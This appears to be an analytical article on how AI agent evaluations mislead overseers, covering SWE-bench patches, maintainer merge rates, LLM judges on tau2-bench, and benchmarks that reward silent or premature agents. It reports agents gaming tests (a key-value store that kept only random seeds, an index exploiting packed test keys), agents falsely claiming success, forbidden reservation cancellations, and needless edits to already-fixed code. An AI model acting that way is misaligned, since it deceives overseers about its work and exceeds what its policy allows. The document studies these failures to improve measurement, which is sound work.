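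One bug report concerned Astropy, a library for astronomers, which silently converted a certain kind of array whenever a user added it to a table. The correct fix deletes the four lines that do the conversion. In all five runs, Claude instead left the conversion in place and added a warning about a future change. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way. Software projects often warn users before changing behavior, so an overseer who skimmed the patch could easily have approved it.

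Mehta looked for warning signs that don't require tests. One program flags an agent that keeps repeating the same three commands. It flagged Gemini on every bug for which Gemini never submitted anything, but the submit rate already shows those failures. Shorter runs were weakly associated with silent semantic failure (a correlation of −0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation).

### When the bug is already fixed

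Mehta also tested whether agents leave code alone when it needs no change. For ten of the bugs, Mehta applied the correct fix before giving the agent the original bug report. The right response was to try to reproduce the bug, find that it was gone and submit nothing. Each of the four models had 50 runs and submitted a patch in 60% to 90% of them. GPT-5 submitted nothing most often, in 40% of its runs. Ranking the agents by submit rate would put those that made the most needless changes first.

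Mehta counts any non-empty patch as a needless change to correct code, so an agent that only added a new test would count too. The study covers only ten bugs and has no human comparison, and a developer given an outdated bug report might well change something too. Even so, needless edits in most runs is a high rate, and each one gives someone an unnecessary patch to review.

Two prompts meant to make agents think before editing had little effect. One asked the agent to explain the bug and its plan first. Claude's resolve rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. The other, which Mehta tried only on GPT-5, asked the agent to write a failing test before changing the code. Its resolve rate went from 44.4% to 44.0%, while the number of silently failed bugs fell from 19 to 16. This prompt seemed to help in three projects and hurt in the other two, where writing the test may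 have used up effort the agent needed for the fix.

Two prompts tested on two models are weak evidence for Mehta's conclusion that a whole class of such prompts doesn't work. The experiment could also have missed a modest improvement, because the intervals around GPT-5's resolve rate extend about eight points either side.

### Is the submit rate a straw man?

The official SWE-bench leaderboard and most published research rank agents by resolve rate, so Mehta's criticism of submission rates doesn't apply to them. Mehta accepts this about serious leaderboards and says the target is deployment monitoring. A company running an agent on its own code rarely has a trustworthy test for each fix, so operators watch whether the run finished and whether it returned a patch.

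Mehta offers no survey of what operators watch, so nobody can say how common the mistake is. But the reply is right that it's difficult to check whether a patch fixes a new bug. SWE-bench has a test for every bug because a developer wrote one when fixing the bug years ago. A newly reported bug has no such test. The company can run its existing tests to see whether the patch breaks anything, but those tests usually passed while the bug was there, so they can't show that the patch fixed it.

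The same difficulty limits one of Mehta's suggestions, running the agent several times. With three attempts at each bug, the share that GPT-5 solves at least once rises from 44% to 58%, but to benefit from the extra attempts, the overseer has to know which patch is correct.

### Tests that reject good patches

The resolve rate is much closer than the submit rate to what an overseer wants to know, but passing tests is still only an indirect sign that a patch works. SWE-bench grades each patch with two sets of tests that the agent never sees. Tests in one set fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the others check that the rest of the program still works. The tests come from the developers' own fix, and developers write tests to check the change they made, not other ways of fixing the bug.

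OpenAI tried to deal with this in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) explains why the company has stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them.

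In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details the bug report left open. One set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the report, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things not requested in the report. One problem comes from a change that fixed three bugs, but its description covers only one of them.

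The 59.4% applies only to problems chosen because a strong model kept failing them, and equals about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. These faults do little harm when agents solve a third of the problems, because most failures are then real, but they matter a great deal once agents solve 80%, because most of the remaining failures may be false fails.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 recited the lines at issue in the Astropy bug, which the related model Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed in all five of Mehta's runs. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the engineers thought nearly impossible from the description alone. In its written reasoning for one of them, it named a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't, and the software version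 that introduced it. A patch recalled from training may be good, but it is poor evidence that the agent could fix a bug it hasn't seen.

OpenAI had a possible motive for retiring this benchmark, because Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But OpenAI published its examples, including embarrassing ones about its own model. Epoch AI, a research institute, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its catalogue entry, *SWE-bench Verified*.

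OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit in which human reviewers judged 34.1% of the benchmark's 731 public problems to be broken, while AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% to be broken. By then, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the human reviewers are right, only 65.9% of the problems are sound, so at least 14 points of that 80.3% must come from broken ones. Some of those passes are probably false, because for 9.4% of the benchmark, the flaw reviewers named most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. To pass the other broken problems, the agent must have guessed, worked out or remembered what the tests required.

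All four models failed on eight of Mehta's 50 bugs in every run. Mehta calls these bugs interpretation traps, because the obvious reading of the bug report points away from the real fix. OpenAI's audit suggests that some may instead have faulty tests. If all eight do, which is the worst case, GPT-5 silently failed on 11 of the remaining 42 bugs, and its SSFR falls from 68% to 56%. The pattern holds, but the exact rates depend on how good the tests are.

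### What maintainers would merge

The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge a submitted patch into the official code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by AI agents. The patches addressed 95 of the benchmark's bugs and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The maintainers were asked to judge each patch as they would in real life, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

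Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores (with a standard error of 2.7), compared with 35 points before it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

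The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's margin of error doesn't account for that uncertainty. The published averages imply that the gap would shrink to about 16 points if the true baseline were 55%, so the main result doesn't depend on the exact baseline. METR also found that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but that result disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time.

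The reasons for rejection matter more to an overseer than the total. Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which makes them false passes by almost any standard. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Those flaws matter to a maintainer who has to look after the code for years, but may not matter to someone who just needs the bug fixed quickly. METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. Letting agents do the same would probably close part of the gap.

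METR's study seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit on false fails. METR's maintainers also reviewed some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of them. But an overly strict test can wrongly reject only patches that are otherwise correct, and METR's older agents probably wrote fewer of those than the models that later raised scores to 80%. OpenAI also audited the problems most likely to be faulty. And with only 27 bugs in METR's sample, the true share with wrongly rejected patches could be close to 20%.

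### Writing the maintainer's judgement into the grader

Having maintainers review every benchmark run would be too slow and expensive, so Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had them write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A patch scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion a maintainer would insist on before accepting the patch. Any other patch earns a weighted score that also reflects qualities such as style and readability.

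The grader uses code for most of what code can check. For example, any tests the agent wrote must fail on the original, broken program, since a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. Other checks limit how many files and lines the patch may change. A language model judges the style. Before Cognition accepts a task, the task's author tries to get a deliberately bad solution past the grader, and also writes a good but unusual solution to see whether the grader rejects it. Most benchmarks would be better if their developers also searched directly for false passes and false fails.

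One task asks for a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, but the patch fails a blocker because later changes to the function would affect only the first line of that warning. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the metric is meant to measure if code works or if it is easy to maintain.

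Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on requirements the agent should work out for itself, such as fixing the same bug in a second place not mentioned in the bug report. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the models listed, scores 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Kimi K3 drops from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new tasks are also bigger, with 89% more changed lines in the reference solutions, so it's unclear how much of each drop comes from the stricter grading.

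Patches that fail a blocker score zero and the others score at most 100%, so the share of patches that clear every blocker is at least as high as the overall score and may be a good deal higher. A score of 45.5% therefore does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches. The benchmark also predicts maintainers' decisions without having maintainers review the patches. The obvious way to validate those predictions would be to repeat METR's experiment on the benchmark's patches.

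Cognition also sells one of the models it ranks. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. On version 2.0 the same model scores 23.9% and falls from third to sixth of the eight models listed, so the new version doesn't appear designed to favor Cognition's product. The bigger problem is that outsiders can't inspect the grading, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* has the label "Not enough info".

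### The database that stopped storing data

An agent that works against the same tests for many rounds has many chances to find their gaps. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had agents write key-value stores, which are simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. They chose these partly because correctness is easy to check. A request for a key should return the value the user last saved under it, byte for byte.

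After about 12 rounds without progress, the agents' program suddenly became about six times faster and passed the correctness checks. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random number generator in the part that answers requests. The benchmark had used a formula to generate each test value from its key and a small starting number called a seed. The program stored only the 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value for each request. This returned the right bytes every time in the benchmark but would have lost any real customer's data.

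Lorica (2026) reports in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that Ion Stoica, one of the researchers, told the story at a conference this autumn. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use it in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* to distinguish two faults in the evaluation. The first, which they call a requirement gap, is that nobody had written down that the database must store what users give it. The second is a model gap, where "model" means the assumptions about where the program will run. The test values were predictable in a way that real data is not. They argue that even a formal proof of correctness would leave both gaps open, because it would show only that the program meets the written requirements under the assumed conditions.

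In the same project, an agent produced a fast index that worked only because the keys in the test data were closely packed whole numbers. With most real keys, it would have silently returned wrong answers. Liu and colleagues recommend scrambling the keys differently in each run, filling the values with random content that the program can't reconstruct, and restarting the database to check that the data is still there. Their system now includes a second agent that searches each new version for tricks like these and adds tests to block them. Krentsel and colleagues warn that extra reviewing agents can't remove the risk if those agents work from the same incomplete requirements. In the database case, a person caught the problem because a sixfold gain looked too good, and a 10% gain might have been accepted.

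## Customer-service agents graded by a language model

A customer-service agent leaves a conversation and perhaps a changed record, and a grader can't tell whether the record is right without knowing what it should have been. Benchmark developers write down the correct final state for each task. A company that answers live requests has no such answer key, so it often relies on an LLM judge, a language model that reads the transcript and returns pass or fail. In a survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 52% of teams used LLM judges and 74% had people check the agent's output, with 39% doing both.

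Sungbin Im's *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (November 2026) tests whether a judge's verdicts can replace the answer key. It uses tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and the agent has to follow a written policy while it looks up and changes records in a database. Im ran each of 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks three times under every combination of two agent models (GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini) and four safeguard settings, for a total of 2,160 episodes.

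### One reservation, four graders

In one episode, a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The policy doesn't allow it, so the agent should refuse. It cancels the reservation anyway, and the conversation ends politely. Im graded the episodes in four ways:

- *Database scoring*, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database with the answer key. The reservation should still be there, so the episode fails.
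- *The LLM judge*, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the log of the agent's actions, but has neither the answer key nor the policy. It passes the episode.
- *The judge with the policy* is the same model with the same prompt plus the full policy document. Seeing the policy would probably not have changed the verdict on the reservation. Human annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent made a forbidden change of this kind, and this judge passed all 11.
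- *The write check* is a simple rule that needs no language model. It asks whether the task called for a change to the database (a "write") and whether a write occurred. Here the answers are no and yes, so the episode fails.

The write check uses one piece of the answer key, which is whether each task should lead to a write. A company could supply this itself by deciding which types of request should lead to one. But the check doesn't test whether a write was correct, so an agent that refunds the wrong order will pass.

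### A judge that agrees with itself

The judge graded every episode twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with database scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. Like the phrase-matching grader in the refund example, it was highly repeatable but did not measure what an overseer would want to know.

When the two methods disagreed, the judge almost always passed the episode. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that database scoring failed, and failed only 17 that database scoring passed. Altogether, the judge failed 95 of the 2,160 episodes, or 4.4%.

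The judge saw only the first 600 characters of each tool result, and the middle of the longest transcripts was cut. To test whether this mattered, Im gave it the full text of 120 episodes, including the 11 with forbidden writes. It now passed 10 of the 11 without the policy and still passed all 11 with it. An episode counted as a pass when the judge's two verdicts differed, but counting it as a fail instead changed the judge's agreement with human labels by at most 1.8 percentage points.

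The judge also missed harm done by a safeguard. In some settings, a second model checked each write before it went through, but it received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail episode, the order's status began at character 950, so the safeguard rejected a legitimate change to the order five times and then ended the episode. Database scoring failed the episode, but the judge passed it. A company that relied on the judge to evaluate this safeguard would not have learned that the safeguard was blocking valid requests.

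### What a dashboard would show

Database scoring can be wrong too, so Im compared all the graders with human labels for 120 episodes, weighted to represent the full 2,160. A rule that passes everything would match the human verdict on the task 56.8% of the time, so people judged the other 43.2% of episodes to be failures. The judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%, which add up, apart from rounding, to the 41.6% on which it disagreed with the human labels.

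In 1,000 such episodes, the agent fails 432 times. The judge catches 33 of these failures, or about 8%, and passes the other 399. It also marks 18 of the 568 successes as failures. The dashboard therefore shows a failure rate of 5.1% (51 episodes), when the true rate is 43.2%.

The same arithmetic works for the other graders. The last two rows are for a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which saw the full transcripts.

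| Grader | False passes | False fails | Failure rate on the dashboard | Real failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database scoring | 7.0% | 11.2% | 47.4% | 84% |
| Write check | 21.6% | 1.9% | 23.5% | 50% |
| LLM judge | 39.9% | 1.8% | 5.1% | 8% |
| LLM judge with policy | 37.8% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 13% |
| Stronger judge | 13.1% | 13.2% | 43.3% | 70% |
| Stronger judge with policy | 0.0% | 42.0% | 85.2% | 100% |

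The human sample is small, so the figures are approximate. The 95% interval for the judge's agreement with people runs from 48% to 69%. The judge marked only 4.4% of the full 2,160 episodes as failures, so sampling error does not explain the low failure rate on the dashboard.

The dashboard's failure rate hardly changes when the true rate does, so it is of little use even for tracking changes. Suppose the company improves the agent until it fails 22% of the time, about half as often as before. If the judge still misses 92% of failures and marks 3% of successes as failures, the dashboard falls from 5.1% to 4.2%. A manager could easily take that for noise and cancel the project that produced the improvement. Statisticians can correct a rate for known grader errors, as a later section explains, but with this judge, small mistakes in the estimated error rates would cause large errors in the corrected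 rate.

### A stronger judge, with and without the policy

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes, which is much better than the smaller judge did. Its dashboard failure rate of 43.3% is almost exactly right, but only because its false passes and false fails cancel out. About three in ten of the failures it reports are really successes, so an engineer who used its list to decide what to fix would waste a lot of time. The errors would also stop cancelling if the agent changed. At the same error rates, the improved agent, which fails 22% of the time, would appear to fail about a third of the time.

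When given the policy, the stronger judge caught all 11 forbidden writes. But it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators had found fully correct, compared with 11 without the policy. The policy made this judge far too strict, although it had made almost no difference to the smaller judge.

A company that switched from the small judge to the stronger one and gave it the policy would therefore see its failure rate rise from 5% to 85%, even though the agent had not changed. These two changes would redefine what counts as a failure, although both sound like improvements.

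The stronger judge without the policy agreed with people on 73.7% of tasks, and the write check agreed with them on 76.6%. Im found no significant difference between the two, but 120 episodes are too few to show that they are equally good. The comparison also favours the write check, because it is given whether each task calls for a write.

### Where the 43% comes from

Im and a product manager at the same company independently labelled the 120 episodes. The product manager had no part in designing the study. They saw the policy, the conversation and the changes the agent made, but not the answer key or any grader's verdict. For each episode they answered the study's three questions, about the task, the policy and the decision to change data. Refusing a request that the policy ruled out counted as handling the task correctly.

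The 43% comes from the question about the task, on which the annotators agreed in 84.2% of episodes. They initially agreed on policy compliance in 65.0% of episodes and on the decision to change data in 75.0%.

Raw agreement makes labels look better than they are, because two people who labelled at random would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

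Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, provide a good example. Two people read 80 test conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, and they agreed on 72 of the 80, or 90%. But most conversations had no defect, so chance agreement was already high:

(15/80 × 9/80) + (65/80 × 71/80) ≈ 0.74

Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.61. In seven of the eight disagreements, one of the two readers had missed a real defect.

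On policy compliance, Im and the second annotator started with a kappa of 0.317. As planned in advance, they then met to clarify the question. They decided to judge compliance by the state at the end of the conversation, ignoring mistakes the agent had already corrected, and independently relabelled all 120 episodes. Raw agreement rose from 65.0% to 74.2%, so they still disagreed about roughly one episode in four despite having the same policy in front of them. Kappa fell slightly, to 0.306. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement had risen from 49% to 63%, because both annotators now called more episodes compliant. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is less sensitive to lopsided labels, rose from 0.315 to 0.595.

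This makes it hard to tell how well any grader measures policy compliance. A rule that calls every episode compliant matches the final labels 68.8% of the time, and none of the four main graders does better. Im sensibly declines to rank them on this question. The low kappa also suggests that the policy is part of the problem, since a company can hardly expect a language model to apply rules consistently when its own staff read them differently.

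The 43% figure is more reliable. Kappa for the task question was 0.686, and the annotators disagreed on 19 of the 120 episodes, which they settled by discussion. Even if all 19 were successes, both annotators had independently called at least 33 other episodes failures. That is 27.5% of the sample before weighting, more than five times the judge's figure. When Im repeated the comparison using only labels on which the annotators had agreed from the start, database scoring and the write check still did better than the judge. But two colleagues may share assumptions about what good service looks like, which no agreement statistic can detect. Im has published the original labels, so outsiders can check them.

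Labels like these are better documented than most. *Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. For scores that decide whether an agent is deployed, it proposes a minimum of 0.80 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. None of Im's three sets of labels is likely to reach that. The correction matters for model judges as well as people. For all 21 judge models in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than chance-corrected agreement.

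Human reviewers aren't always more accurate than a language-model judge. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compared ways of reviewing a business agent's live conversations. For one agent, reviewers working alone were right about task completion 67.9% of the time, the judge alone 75.6%, and reviewers working with the judge 82.1%. The study gives no confidence intervals, so this ranking could be due to chance.

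### Newer agents and other judges

Im's agents ran on models from April 2025, and all the judges came from one vendor and used very similar prompts. The airline tasks also tempt agents to break rules. Without safeguards, agents made forbidden writes in 19.3% of airline episodes but only 0.8% of retail ones, so the problem may be much rarer in a business with simpler policies. The sample is also small, with only 11 forbidden writes. A judge that catches nearly a quarter of such writes on average would still have about a 5% chance of missing all 11.

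*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 tau2-bench episodes from newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. These agents failed about 22% of airline and retail episodes by database scoring, compared with 46.6% in Im's study. So the 43% is a poor guide to newer agents, but Advani found that judges still had trouble spotting their failures.

In 616 of the 1,730 failures, the agent claimed success in its last message, but the database contradicted the claim. Advani calls this false success and asked five judge models, using several prompts, to distinguish it from real success. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65, even with the task's full specification.

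The judges rated agents that admitted failure as less successful than agents that failed but claimed success. They seem to have taken confident closing language as evidence that the work was done. An overseer who used these scores to choose between two equally capable agents would tend to pick the one that falsely claims success.

A simple classifier trained on the wording of labelled episodes reached about 0.83. When Advani flagged the most suspicious 10% of episodes, the classifier caught 72% of false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. But about half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and the classifier did much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. It is better suited to choosing which conversations a person should read than to producing a failure rate.

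### Checking the steps

The cancelled reservation is a different kind of failure, because the agent did cancel it, as it claimed. To catch the mistake, a judge has to compare what the agent did with what the policy allows.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this by planting faults in a simulated support desk. For example, an agent might refund the right amount without first checking that the customer was eligible. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the matching runs without faults just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from sound ones.

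The same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs when it was told to check every step against the procedure. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged nearly all the faults, but also every clean run. If a report gave only the share of faults caught, the smaller model would look excellent even though it failed to distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

Mohammadi's result looks more encouraging than Im's, but the task was easier. The correct procedure was a fixed six-step script and each faulty run contained one planted error, whereas tau2-bench's policies are long documents with many conditions. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on guidelines closer to real policies. They generated 318 conversations in which agents broke written guidelines for airlines, insurers or healthcare companies, favouring violations that an LLM judge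 had already missed. GPT-4o caught 51% to 57% of the violations, depending on the industry, while Gemini 3 Pro caught 91% to 95%.

Newer judges are better at this, but Gemini 3 Pro still got every turn right in only about half of the conversations, though it had to name the relevant guideline as well as spot violations. Yang and colleagues found both of the faults seen in Im's judges among GPT-5's errors. GPT-5 sometimes invented requirements when the agent had followed the rules, and sometimes passed an agent that had come close to following them but broken them.

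A judge may do better if it knows what should happen in each task. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave a judge a list of subgoals for tau2-bench airline tasks and compared its verdicts with a person's. Agreement (kappa) was 0.84 in one test and 0.71 in another, but each covered only about ten episodes. Advani's judges gained almost nothing from similar information. A list of subgoals is also a form of answer key, which a live service usually lacks.

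### When the judge notices and the number doesn't change

The food-ordering agent's tests show that an automatic check can miss a failure even when a judge has noticed it. Zhang and colleagues examined 220 test conversations in which an LLM judge scored the agent and could add a note about any suspected bug. The judge wrote notes for 125 of them, but the automatic check that decided whether a conversation passed reported no failures.

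The judge could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone of voice, and personalised the service. It had no score for problems such as losing track of the cart or ignoring a customer's confirmation. Of 114 notes about such problems, 113 accompanied a bad score for "brand voice". The judge's scores did not affect the automatic check, which looked only for crashes, missing replies and a few fixed conditions.

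In one batch of 100 conversations, the check reported a failure rate of 0%, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 separate defects. The test conversations deliberately included many difficult situations, so ordinary customers would probably encounter fewer defects. A better judge would not have changed the 0%, because the metric was mis-specified and the judge's findings were not connected to the verdict. The remedy was to connect them.

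### Web agents, lenient judges and strict rules

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) is the closest comparison with Im's study. It had experts review 1,302 episodes of agents using websites, then compared their verdicts with those of 12 LLM judges and with the benchmarks' own rules. On WebArena, a set of tasks on imitations of real types of website, the failure rates were as follows:

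| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Benchmark's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.9% | 35.9% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 50.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7% | 47.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 77.6% | 72.4% | 81.6% |

The judge was too lenient with every agent, as in Im's study, though by 5 to 19 points instead of 38. The rules were too strict. One required the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gave the park's name in a full sentence failed. Scoring against an answer key can therefore also produce a wrong failure rate. In Im's study, database scoring wrongly failed 11.2% of episodes.

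The web judges often accepted the agent's account of its actions. One customer asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Another agent opened the wrong product page but described it as the right one, and the judge accepted that description.

None of the 12 judges had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the episodes each one passed were failures. For Im's judge, 58% of passes were correct, but 57% of all the episodes were successes, so a pass gave an overseer almost no information about whether an episode had succeeded. On WebArena, only about 38% of episodes succeeded, and 70% of the GPT-4o judge's passes were correct, so its verdicts were informative.

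The judge and the rules could still mislead someone choosing between agents. The experts found that GPT-4o failed less often than Qwen2.5-VL, but the judge and the rules both ranked Qwen higher. The agents' failure counts differed by only two episodes out of 78 under the judge, three under the rules and seven under the experts, so none of the three graders had enough episodes to settle which agent was better.

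## Scores that can improve when the agent does worse

Under the database scoring in Im's study, an episode passes when the final database matches the answer key. If the agent should refuse the request, the correct final database is the unchanged one, so an agent that never replies also passes. A metric becomes inverted in this way when it rewards something that a worse agent can also produce, sometimes more easily than a good one. Other examples are getting the same result on every run, which an agent can do by always failing, and written reasoning that never mentions cheating, which an agent can produce while cheating.

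### An agent that does nothing

Tau-bench is the predecessor of the benchmark Im used. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) calculated that a silent agent, which ends every conversation at once, passes 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent that used GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks.

The silent agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, find that it is non-refundable and refuse. The benchmark checks the final database and, for some tasks, whether the agent's replies contain particular text. The tasks the silent agent passes require no change to the database and no particular text. A few others require only trivial text, such as "4". An agent that prints the whole database in its reply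 passes those too, which brings its score to 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks.

Repeating each task makes the silent agent look even better next to other agents. To measure dependability, tau-bench proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. The silent agent does nothing on every attempt, so it scores 38% however large k is. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores 60% when k is 1 but only about 13% when k is 4 (0.6 to the power of 4), which is about a third of the silent agent's score.

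The score can also rise when an agent breaks. Suppose an agent refuses 40% of the forbidden requests and completes 30% of the other tasks. Its score is 0.38 × 40% + 0.62 × 30%, or about 34%. If a software fault then makes it crash at the start of every conversation, its score rises to 38%.

Some of that credit is arguably deserved, since a crash does less damage than cancelling a reservation against the rules. But the airline wants to know how often the agent deals with requests, and a customer who hears nothing still doesn't know whether a refund is coming. Newer agents, such as the ones Advani studied, score much higher than 38%, so a silent agent would no longer beat them, but this kind of grader still passes some of the conversations in which a good agent crashes.

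### Is the task wrong, or the grader?

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions a benchmark should meet. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark tests. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes an episode if and only if the agent completed the task.

KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics chips, had a problem with task validity. It left the correct results in the chip's memory, where a program could copy them instead of calculating them, so a model could produce the right output without showing that it could write the program. One SWE-bench task had poor outcome validity. It asked for a fix to how a plotting library handles missing values, but the test covered only rows in which both coordinates were missing, so it passed a patch that stops with an error when just one is missing.

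The silent agent is harder to classify, and Zhu and colleagues do so inconsistently. In their introduction, they call it a failure of task validity, because the agent passes without knowing any airline rules. But in their detailed assessment of tau-bench, they mark all ten checks for task validity as satisfied and record the fault under outcome validity, because the answer key is too easy to match. In their assessment of WebArena, where a silent agent passes 4.4% of tasks, they again list the fault under task validity.

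The answer depends on what the task is. If it is to leave the reservation alone, the silent agent completed it without the relevant ability, and the developers need a different task. They could add a second request that the agent should grant, so that doing nothing fails. If the task is to check the ticket and tell the customer no, the silent agent didn't complete it and the grader made a mistake. This second description seems to fit tau-bench better, and it suggests a simpler repair, having the grader check the reply for a refusal. Nine of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had no published results for a trivial agent, so their users had little chance of noticing such a problem.

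### No credit for asking

Agents should sometimes hold back because they don't yet know enough to act. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely cited test of how well models use software tools, includes 800 tasks in which a user makes several requests in turn. In half of them, something the model needs is missing at one point. The user might ask it to buy shares without naming the company, or the tool it needs might be unavailable. According to the benchmark's documentation, the model should ask for what is missing or explain the problem.

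Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the scoring program skips the turn where the user hasn't made clear which company they mean. A model that picks a company and places an order gets the same credit for that turn as one that asks. The user is a fixed script that supplies the missing detail on the next turn, whatever the model did. If the model then asks another question, perhaps to confirm the order, it gets no answer and fails the task, because the program requires an action on every turn where the answer key has one.

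The developers checked this turn at first but removed the check eight days later, in November 2024, explaining that they would assess whether the model performs correctly once it has the missing information. A bad guess can still make the model fail the task if it leaves the simulated files or accounts in the wrong state for later turns, but often it doesn't. Liu and Han looked for premature attempts to change something, such as placing an order or moving a file. GPT-5.4 had made one in 16.4% of the incomplete tasks it passed, and a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, in 45.1%.

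Each incomplete task has a complete version, so Liu and Han could measure how well a model decides whether to act. In 223 pairs, the right response to the complete request was to change something. A model should act on the complete request but not on the incomplete one. Liu and Han's measure averages how often it does each, so a model that always acts or always asks scores 50%. They then instructed GPT-5.4 to act immediately and not ask questions.

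| GPT-5.4 | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Acts when the request is complete | 83.4% | 97.8% |
| Holds back when something is missing | 78.0% | 65.9% |
| Average of the two | 80.7% | 81.8% |
| Official score on tasks with a missing value | 31.5% | 45.0% |

The official score rose by 13.5 points, while the average barely changed (the 95% interval for the change runs from −2.5 to +4.8 points). Premature actions rose by 12.1 points and needless hesitation fell by 14.4, so whether the agent got worse depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If complete and incomplete requests are equally common, the agent is worse if a premature action does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a needless question. That is very likely for share orders, which nobody can recall. If only one request in ten is incomplete, a premature action would have to do nearly 11 times as much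 harm. The official score would be higher in either case, so an overseer can't tell from it which situation applies.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the higher score. Liu and Han examined all 83 tasks that changed from fail to pass. In about 55% of them, GPT-5.4 had originally asked its question, received the information and then taken no action on a later turn. With the instruction, it kept going. Liu and Han read ten of the 83 line by line and found no case where the model had guessed the missing value. But the scoring neither rewards nor penalises guessing as such, so a developer who tunes a model for a higher score could make it guess more often without any warning in the result.

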